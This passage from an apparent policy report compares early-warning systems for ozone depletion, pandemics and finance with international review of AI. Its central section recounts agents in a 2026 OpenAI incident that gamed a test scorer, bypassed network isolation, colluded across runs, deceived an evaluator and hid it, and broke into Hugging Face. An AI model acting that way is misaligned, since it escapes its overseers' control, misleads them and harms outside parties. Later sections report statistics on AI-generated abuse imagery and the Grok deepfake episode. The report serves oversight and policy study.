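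#### The gas that should not have been there

Production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010, and countries reported almost none. Two scientific networks, one belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other an international research collaboration, kept measuring CFC-11 in the air at remote sites around the world. In 2018 scientists using these measurements announced that emissions had been rising, according to NOAA's *WMO Releases Final Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021).

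The signal was a small slowdown in the decline of CFC-11. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts the fall in the gas's concentration at 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but only about 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a roughly constant share of CFC-11 each year, so a slower decline means that more is entering the air. The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points is about 15,000 tonnes a year. The scientists' full calculation in 2018 gave 13,000 extra tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5,000 either way.

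They then had to rule out an innocent explanation for the extra gas. Old foam and refrigerators still contain large amounts of CFC-11, which leaks out slowly. But a sudden increase in these leaks was unlikely, according to the available estimates. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had also grown, which indicated that most of the extra gas came from the north.

Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, downwind of the Chinese coast, helped to locate the source of the emissions. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60% of the global increase to eastern China, give or take 40 percentage points. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, says that monitoring at the time was too sparse to locate the rest.

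*Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), reports that more than 85% of the foam companies EIA surveyed in China confirmed using CFC-11. EIA's *World’s most successful green treaty threatened by a chemical nightmare* points out that the treaty's own monitoring and compliance system had missed this for years. That system depends heavily on self-reporting by governments.

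#### What the parties did

CFC-11 was already banned, so the parties did not need to tighten any limit. In November 2018 they asked the treaty's scientific panel for a special report. They also reminded one another of their reporting duties and of the need to fight illegal production, and China introduced nationwide enforcement measures. Global emissions fell by about 26% in 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 level. The special report came out in 2021, after the parties had acted and emissions had fallen.

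UNEP credits the parties' swift response for the drop. The timing supports this, but emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had begun to fall around 2016 and 2017, before the announcement. According to EIA, the data from Chinese enforcement also did not explain the scale of the emissions. Publicity and enforcement probably caused most of the drop, though their exact share is unknown.

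The extra emissions did modest damage. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that they will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years, though the delay could have become significant if the emissions had continued at the same rate. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2021* (2021), the parties have since worked on the monitoring gaps, including through an EU-led pilot project to find a site for another station.

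The same kind of monitoring has had less success with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol now covers. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) found that emissions in 2023 exceeded what countries had reported by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. The gap was about the same as the year before, even though the excess emissions are widely known.

### What separated success from failure

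| | COVID-19 | Taper tantrum | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger begins | By December 2019 | Builds up over years of low interest rates | 2013 |
| Detection | WHO learns on 31 December 2019 | IMF group lists the risk in February 2013 | Scientists publish in 2018 |
| Warning | All governments on 5 January 2020; emergency declared on 30 January | Closed briefing of ministers and mixed public messages in April 2013 | Public, in 2018 |
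| Response | Most governments act in March 2020 | Little that evaluators could trace | Emissions back to earlier level in 2019 |

Early detection did not decide the outcome. Ozone scientists were by far the slowest to notice the danger in their field, yet they got the best result. They had time because the ozone layer changes slowly, and the remedy was already well known when they published.

#### Measurement that nobody can veto

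Scientists could sample the air on a South Korean island without China's permission. If the Montreal Protocol had relied only on national reports, the CFC-11 emissions from eastern China might have continued for many more years. WHO similarly learned of COVID-19 from media reports and a local bulletin before it received any formal notification. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectors or monitoring network of its own.

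AI has no measurement equivalent to an air sample. A tonne of CFC-11 is the same in every laboratory, and scientists could estimate average global emissions for 2014 to 2016 to within about 4%. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up based on public test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can measure some physical quantities, such as the electricity a data centre uses, but the same amount of electricity could train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

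#### A duty to tell

A legal duty to notify gives an international body the right to ask questions, even when the first signal comes from another source. The duty is weakest where reporting harms the country that reports. In November 2021, for example, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

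Outbreaks are also hard to keep secret. Patients turn up in hospitals, relatives talk, and any laboratory with a sample can sequence the virus. An AI company can keep a dangerous result from an internal test private, so open sources are a much poorer substitute for a duty to notify in AI than in health. The Regulations also place that duty on governments, which in the case of AI would first have to learn of the result from the company.

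Finance is a closer match to AI on this point, because banks, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence about their own weaknesses. But bank supervisors can usually compel banks to hand it over, and have decades of experience reading it. Few countries have an AI regulator with comparable powers, and the European Commission gained such powers only in August 2026.

#### A response agreed in advance

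The ozone treaty already required countries to phase out CFC-11, so the discovery of new emissions in 2018 raised a question of enforcement rather than policy. WHO's declaration in January 2020 came with advice on testing, isolation and contact tracing, but each government had to decide how far to follow it, and many waited. The finance ministers heard policy options but left without agreeing on a response.

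The adjustment procedure was only one reason the ozone treaty worked. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty gave developing countries money to switch to them and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. No government thought that giving up CFCs would leave it weaker than its rivals. But many governments regard leadership in AI as a source of economic and military power, so a country might refuse to be bound by a two-thirds vote on limits for its best models. The United States rejected the amended health rules even after a pandemic that threatened everyone.

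#### Safety for the person who speaks

The people who first notice a danger are often junior, and their employer or government may not welcome the warning. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new pneumonia at the end of December 2019. A Chinese government inquiry later found the reprimand improper, but by then Li had died of COVID-19. The International Health Regulations let WHO keep a source confidential when it has good reason, but this does not protect a source whom the local authorities have already identified.

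Much milder pressure can also suppress warnings. In a 2013 survey, fewer than 20% of the IMF's more junior staff agreed that employees could challenge the traditional way of doing things. Some officials also told evaluators that the IMF was too hesitant to raise risks urgently when this meant criticising influential members. A group of economists from those junior grades, working outside the regular process, spotted the taper risk in February 2013. In AI, the people closest to a danger mostly work for the company that makes the product.

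#### How much time there is

Each system works at a pace that suits its hazard. Health officials have deadlines measured in hours, finance ministers meet every six months, and the ozone panels report every four years. No single pace suits AI, because its risks develop at different speeds. A stolen model or a newly discovered way to break into software can spread as fast as a virus or faster, while a loss of trust in images, like damage to the ozone layer, may take years.

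A five-year delay in detection set back the ozone layer's recovery by about a year. If AI capabilities keep growing at the rates the UN Panel cites for software tasks, in five years AI could complete tasks about 380 times as long as it can now at the slower rate, and about 33,000 times as long at the faster one.

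## Can international reviews keep up with AI agents?

Both global reviews had named AI agents as a danger before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio, at a session on the Safety Report that February, described a key emerging risk from agents that can work for long periods, hold login details, use the internet and interact with one another, which leaves people with less oversight. This is a fair description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face less than five months later. But in the report, Bengio and colleagues had judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

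In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called agents a "step change" for governance. It found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and it saw growing evidence that some already broke them. It wrote that existing oversight did not reliably catch agents that hid their goals or behaved differently when they recognised a test. The Panel also mentioned new risks, still poorly understood, from groups of interacting agents. It wanted rules on liability and incident reporting to account for who controls an agent.

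The Panel's July warning proved right sooner than its members could have known. Agents at OpenAI had been breaking rules since May, and the attack on Hugging Face began nine days after the report came out. But the warning was general and included no company, test or date, so a security team could hardly have used it to decide what to watch for that week.

In 2025 members of an international network of government testing institutes, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and the European Commission, also tested agents together in the network's third joint exercise. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes ran open and closed models on tasks from public tests. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, and paid less attention to how well the models did.

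That was a sensible aim for a young field, and it should make later results from different countries easier to compare. But the exercise did not produce a warning about any particular model. An exercise based on public tests can't show what a company's newest agents are doing on the company's own network, where the trouble started in 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's thematic brief on the incident. It reports that, with no person directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate, deceived an evaluator and concealed the deception, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

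METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the attack. Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. The attack grew out of attempts to fool the automatic scorer of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Together the agents reached goals that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to collect information for the rest.

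Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent had inferred that the company hosted the answers. METR found that most agents joined out of curiosity about the scorer, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct answer but wrote as if the scorer would also check their method, though it did not. Some agents refused to take part, and one post called the attack "clearly unethical".

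| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unauthorised agent activity begins at OpenAI | |
| 1 July | UN Panel publishes its first annual report | |
| 7 July | OpenAI starts the ExploitGym runs behind the attack | |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing which model was responsible | 6 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 10 |
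| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 11 |
| 28 July | Date of the entry in the OECD's incident monitor | 18 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 47 |
| 21 September | UN Panel publishes its brief | 73 |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach between 51 and 81 days after the unauthorised activity began, depending on when in May it started. The Panel's brief came 62 days after the disclosure.

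Hugging Face lost time at the assessment step. Its security software combined the first signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not rate the alert as critical, so it never alerted the on-call staff. OpenAI had the information that Hugging Face lacked, but took ten days to connect its own agents to the breach. It told the public within a day of making that connection. The delay in July came mostly from failing to recognise the problem, much less from reluctance to publish.

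The international bodies could do little at this stage. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports that the agents also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, but not into the company's core platform. The entry appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a public register, but the incident had already been in the news.

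#### The weeks nobody outside examined

METR's investigation improved the evidence a good deal, but it left a gap in the period that matters most for early warning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days OpenAI had first planned. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete.

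OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, which OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference. It also excluded the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's handling of the affair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR did not carry out a full investigation of root causes and had been open about this.

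The May activity offered the best chance to prevent the breach. If OpenAI's staff had recognised it at the time and reported it within the 15 days California allows for critical incidents, an authority would have known by 15 June at the latest, 25 days before the attack. An outside investigation of those weeks might have shown who noticed what, and why what they noticed did not stop the July runs.

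#### What outsiders found on a wiki

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported a second case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions while working on web-search tasks. The researchers think these agents were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. They also believe OpenAI had discovered the activity and said nothing.

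This is AI's closest equivalent so far to the air samples that exposed the banned ozone-destroying gas. Agents that use the public internet leave traces that outsiders can find without the developer's permission. However, the method can't detect agents that stay inside a company's network. The wiki's owner had also been deleting the messages, presumably without knowing that they might be evidence of more than a nuisance.

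### What the UN Panel concluded

The attack had not happened when the Panel published its July report, so the Panel could not have planned a brief about it then. The brief was therefore a test of whether the Panel could depart from its calendar, and it did so reasonably fast. The brief came out 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. METR took the first 36 of those days to publish the investigation that the Panel relied on. The Panel needed another 26, less than half the two months between the newest benchmark data in the annual report and that report's publication.

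Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the summer of 2026, all three occurred together in a real system.

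The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief explains two ways this can happen. In *reward hacking*, a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the scoring. A developer can fix its network security in weeks, but if its training methods produce such behaviour, the behaviour may return in the next model.

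The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It also did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, since stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, but made no recommendations.

#### Was it a warning?

The brief mostly assessed a past event. Hugging Face had known about the breach for more than two months, and developers who followed the news had had METR's account for nearly four weeks. The brief contained little that could change what they did next.

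The Panel did look ahead in its brief, arguing that safeguards designed today may fail against agents that can understand and plan around them, and that a local failure could spread across companies and borders. The danger was also still growing. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's models had beaten its hardest simulated network. Governments that read the brief in September had 71 days before that report to ask developers how they isolated agents during tests.

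But the brief gave them no reason to do this in September rather than the following spring. A ministry deciding whether to inspect a laboratory needs an estimate of the probability. A rough range that showed how members disagreed would have been more useful than no estimate. The Panel may have feared that a number would look more reliable than it was, which is a fair concern when there is only one well-documented case.

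The public message was also stronger than the finding. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News report, used "unravelling" in its first sentence. One company's failure to follow basic security practice is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The wider research on agents that the Panel reviewed supports the claim better. But a minister who read only the news would have seen a general warning with no indication of how likely or urgent the danger was.

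The brief also reached readers outside the companies' home countries. Shang (2026), in *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, covered it on the day of its release for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article reported the Panel's view that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern, and that following this evidence is one of the Panel's important duties. A company's blog post about its own failure would probably carry less weight in Beijing than an account from a panel with Chinese members.

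### The critics' case

The most developed criticism comes from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three researchers in Sweden. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* argues that the Panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the paper does not oppose the idea of one.

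They first ask why the Panel chose this case. They argue that presenting the breach as the prime example of a new kind of risk assumes that something peculiar to agents caused it. It could equally be a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. A different first subject would have led readers to think about who built the system and what incentives the builders had to secure it.

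The press release partly answers this criticism, since it gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. METR also found behavior with no close equivalent in ordinary security failures, such as hundreds of separate test runs pooling their work. Still, the critics have a strong point about this incident, because a properly isolated network would have protected Hugging Face whatever goals the agents had.

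The disagreement is about whether good conventional security will hold against future agents. If it will, the critics are right that governments should mainly make companies practise it. Otherwise, governments also need to worry about the goals agents are trained to pursue. The British result in December supports the view that agents will learn to defeat such security, because the test network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. However, the test was too easy in other respects to settle the question.

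#### Who did it?

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the brief describes the agents. They argue that the harmful shortcut was the logical route, not a malfunction, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak. They quote the sentence "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which describes the failure of a piece of OpenAI's internal software without mentioning any person or company. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it.

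The Panel anticipated this objection. In a note in the brief, it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and access. The critics reply that the Panel did not follow its own note. Elsewhere, the Panel compares the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people and writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group.

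The dispute over motives supports the critics here. Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI studied the same attack and explained it in three different ways, which is a reason to be wary of reading intentions into an agent's notes. The notes may still be useful if agents tend to write about a forbidden action before they take it, because a monitor can then use the text as a signal without deciding whether it expresses a real intention.

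#### Would liability have been the better answer?

Third, they object that the Panel offers mainly technical remedies and gives too little attention to holding companies liable. They argue that liability for misconduct already gives governments enough reason to act, and that a government relying on it wouldn't need to take a position on whether AI might one day escape control, a question on which experts disagree.

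The brief does discuss liability. In a passage the critics quote, the Panel calls civil liability an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible. It lists three difficulties with advanced AI: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. It also suggests that insurers could reward safer behaviour. The critics' complaint is therefore about emphasis, which the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate partly explains.

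Other work supports both sides. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find and fix dangers before they cause harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that agents create long, branching and partly opaque causal chains, which courts will struggle to follow. A paper from IMDA, Singapore's infocommunications and media regulator, works through a hypothetical case under two kinds of rule, one that makes a company pay only if it was careless and one that makes it pay regardless.

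The three difficulties with liability that the Panel describes are smaller in the Hugging Face case than in most. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible, the Panel itself found that basic precautions were missing, and nobody has suggested that the losses were more than the company could pay. A brief about this incident could have given these facts more weight. But Hugging Face could not have sued anyone on 16 July, because it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Lawsuits are also slow, and the threat of one gives a company a reason to describe its failures narrowly. Liability might well have made OpenAI more careful in May, but it would not have helped other companies learn what to look for in July.

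#### How the Panel chooses

The critics' last concern is the Panel's opacity. They made most of this argument before the breach, in a review of the July report titled *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They could not tell how the Panel had chosen and ranked its subjects, or why it gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. The emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The critics did not doubt those members' integrity, but thought readers should be able to see whether the ranking came from the evidence or from the members' interests.

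They also wanted to know more about the Panel's funding and its members' interests. The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. It does not publish its members' declarations of interest, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Four days after the brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to funders of the AI companies it had assessed.

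Tucker and colleagues wrote that the lack of detail was not evidence of capture. It does, however, cause a practical problem for early warning. Because the Panel chooses the subjects of its briefs without published criteria, a government can't tell whether the members examined a danger missing from the briefs and found it minor, or never looked at it. The proposed remedy would take little effort. The Panel would publish how it sets its priorities, what counts as consensus and what the dissenting members think.

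### A watch that starts before release

Monitoring of agents that began only when a company released a product would have missed this incident, because the harm began during training and testing. The EU's AI Act largely exempts that stage. California requires quarterly summaries on the internal use of models, but these would probably have arrived too late to prevent an attack that took days.

The first requirement is a trigger that applies inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that the incident meets at least two indicators on a list for loss of control: an agent acquired resources it had no authority to use, and it pursued a goal in a situation where the goal no longer fitted what people wanted. Unauthorised acquisition makes a much better trigger, because the company can check its logs to see whether an agent reached a forbidden network, while the second indicator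 depends on the kind of judgement about goals that has divided the investigators.

The reporting trigger must also allow for the work these agents do. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, and a duty to report every attempt would make the few serious cases hard to find. Developers could instead report when an agent leaves the systems assigned to it or when isolated runs make contact with each other, since neither should happen in any test. Both have happened at OpenAI, and developers can report them without having to decide what the agent wanted.

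A company under attack needs to know whose agents are responsible. Hugging Face disclosed its attack on 16 July without knowing this, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published the same month, includes ten principles for managing agents, among them traceable identity, records that others can audit, stability when many agents interact, and the ability to interrupt an agent. Traceable identity would be of little use if agents could remove it, and OpenAI's agents were researching how to alter their own transcripts, so the developer would have to record each agent's identity somewhere the agents can't reach.

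Website owners also need somewhere to report what they find. The volunteers who ran the German wiki had evidence of agents working together on a large scale, and deleted it as they would any unwanted posts. An international contact point that accepts such reports from anyone could compare them across sites and countries. It would receive a lot of ordinary spam, but the reports would be one of the few sources of evidence that no developer can redact.

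Testing has to change too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behaviours behind the breach in hand-made test environments and concluded that current alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intended, do not cover most of them. Even tests designed to find these behaviours would probably have missed them, because realistic scenarios take so much skilled work to build. The study offers an automated method that brings out rare behaviours with much less computing power. Reproducing a known failure is easier than finding an unknown one, so it is not yet clear how well the method will work on the next incident. The government institutes could try it in their next joint exercise, with groups of agents that are supposed to stay apart.

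Someone also has to compile the cases. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) begins this work with a public dataset of 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, and grades the quality of the evidence behind each entry. The dataset probably has so few incidents because few companies publish them. In September, OpenAI issued a framework for reporting misalignment (listed in the references of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026), and in October METR reported on its attempts to defeat the company's internal monitoring of agents. These steps are useful, but they cover only one developer, which can change its framework at any time.

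## Can they detect harm from models that generate images, sound and video?

Reviewers can detect harm from generated images, sound and video fairly easily. A faked nude photograph or a forged speech usually does its harm by reaching an audience, so people outside the company can see it almost at once, whereas OpenAI's agents broke rules on the company's own network for weeks before outsiders knew. But reviewers struggle to judge how much harm generated media does, whether that harm is growing, and how governments should respond together.

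Some of the harm still stays hidden. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice for a phone call speaks to one person, who may never learn that the voice was fake or may be too embarrassed to report the loss. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may share it only in a private chat.

### Counts of abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts search for material and assess reports from the public, then classify each item under British law. They count realistic AI-generated material separately from cartoons and drawings.

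| Realistic AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |

Most of these figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 items leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images.

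The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited the 2025 total in July and described such material as "increasing exponentially", but the total rose by only 14% in 2025. The number of stills fell by about a third, while videos increased more than 260-fold from a base of 13. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Number of AI videos of child sexual abuse increases sharply* (2025) reported 1,286 videos for the first half of 2025, which leaves about 2,150 for the second half, a rise of roughly two-thirds.

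How high the newest figure looks also depends on the year it is compared with. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that the 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 were 40% more than in the whole of 2025. That was still fewer than in the whole of 2024, but at that pace the 2026 total would be nearly twice the 2024 number. The half-year count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), so it doesn't show whether the number of videos has kept rising.

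The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what people report. Its analysts believe that offenders moved from still images to videos when several open-source video models came out in 2025. That would explain why still images fell, but the IWF doesn't record whether offenders switched. The IWF's figure for 2024 has also changed, from the 245 reports originally given, according to heise online's *Watchdog*, to 193, probably because the newer figure covers only realistic material. The 2025 total is double the older figure and 154% higher than the newer one.

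A more serious weakness is that better forgeries are harder to count, so the count could fall because the models had improved. Analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the real victim it depicts, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI images made up 1% of all the abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025. If just 1% of the rest were AI images that analysts had mistaken for photographs, the true AI count would be nearly double.

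For early warning, the first example of a new kind of material may matter more than the yearly total. In early 2024, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation saw a fully synthetic abuse video of very poor quality. The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* calls it "our first warning" of where the technology was heading. Such videos appeared in large numbers about a year later.

#### A false alarm in America

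In the United States, companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to a tipline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. A review body that relied on these totals would have seen a more than 300-fold increase in two years.

Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon had been scanning data meant for training its models and had found matches to known child sexual abuse images. None of the reports concerned AI-generated images. Many probably didn't concern abuse at all, because Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much.

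For six months, newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill treated the tipline's figures as evidence of huge numbers of AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing such material, about 1 in 200 of the AI-related reports. A warning threshold based on the total would have set off a false alarm and directed attention to a company that was trying to clean its training data.

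### Counts of political forgeries

The UN Panel's figure of 82 political deepfakes in 38 countries comes from *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future. (A *deepfake* is a realistic AI imitation of a person's face, voice or body.) The company's researchers collected audio and video fakes of heads of state, other elected officials, candidates and journalists from July 2023 to July 2024, and labelled each one by hand according to its target and purpose.

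The largest group of these political deepfakes, 27%, promoted scams. Another 26% attributed false statements to someone, 16% were electioneering, and character assassination and fake pornography made up 11% each.

The study describes one year well, but it can't show a trend unless someone repeats it with the same method. Its data were two years old when the Panel cited them. The study also leaves out still images and people who aren't prominent, so it may miss the most effective forgeries. Recorded Future cites a survey in which 73% of people correctly identified a deepfake of someone familiar, compared with 44% for someone unfamiliar.

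A continuous tracker would suit a standing review better. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* has tracked the use of deepfakes around elections worldwide since September 2023. It covers "significant" cases, so its numbers may change partly because its staff change what they consider significant.

Even a perfect tracker would be too slow to help with some forgeries. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording of a party leader discussing electoral fraud appeared online during a media blackout. Election officials and platforms had hours to respond. An annual report can give them only general help in preparing for similar recordings.

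### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. Users found that it would edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed. Governments on several continents responded within weeks.

- Late 2025: The first reports of these images emerged, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a law firm's summary.
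- Start of January 2026: X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X over reports of Grok-generated explicit deepfakes* quotes the statement.
- 5 January: Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, announced that it had made urgent contact with X and xAI (NTD's *UK, EU Demand Answers From X Over Reports Grok Generated Explicit, Child-Like Images*). It gave X until 9 January to explain itself.
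- About 9 January: Grok's account began telling users that only paying subscribers could use its image tools. Three days later, non-paying users could still generate images through another part of X, as Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal* found.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day (Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) describes both blocks as temporary.
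- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, as the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reported that day.
- By 14 January: The European Commission had ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, extending an earlier order (The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026)).
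- By 20 January: X announced that it had blocked users from creating such images, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images* (2026).
- 26 January: The Commission opened a formal inquiry, reported by Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*. The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) adds that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks as EU law requires.

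X first held users responsible, then restricted who could use the tool, and finally changed what the tool would do. The UN Panel later argued for this kind of shift, "from content moderation to system architecture". The tool can make images in seconds, faster than a regulator can remove them one by one.

Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship" in reply to a post asking why nobody was looking at other AI platforms. The question was fair, because apps that "undress" people in photographs were a problem well before Grok. Answering it would require running the same test on every major image tool. Britain plans to let designated authorities test whether models can produce sexual images of children, but the IWF points out that companies still have no legal duty to run such tests before release.

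#### Who warned, and who coordinated?

The first Safety Report, in January 2025, had described sexual deepfakes and AI-generated abuse material as harms of general-purpose AI, and the IWF published its figures on videos that July. But these warnings were general, like the UN Panel's warning about agents, and a regulator could not have learned from them that the next tool to cause trouble would be a chatbot on a major social network.

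The global bodies could hardly have coordinated the response. The UN Panel had no members until 12 February. The Safety Report came out that month, but the evidence it covered ended just before the episode. The OECD's incident monitor can only pick up incidents after the news has reported them. The Panel's July report came almost six months after Ofcom announced its first contact with X. It discussed sexual deepfakes without naming Grok in the main text, and listed child safety as a possible subject for a future brief.

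Governments mostly acted separately, each under its own laws. French prosecutors widened an existing criminal case against X, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global backlash over Grok-generated explicit deepfakes*. Engadget mentions reports that Britain had discussed a coordinated response with its allies. The EU came closest to a joint response, because the Commission's inquiry covers 27 countries. On 10 February, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and child-protection groups around the world called for a global ban on "nudify" apps, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

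Governments could tell without an expert panel that these images were harmful, and a faster report would probably have changed little in January. But they would have benefited from an agreed estimate of how many images Grok had produced and a comparison with its competitors. Only the company could count every image users had made, since the public could see only those posted on X.

### What the counts miss

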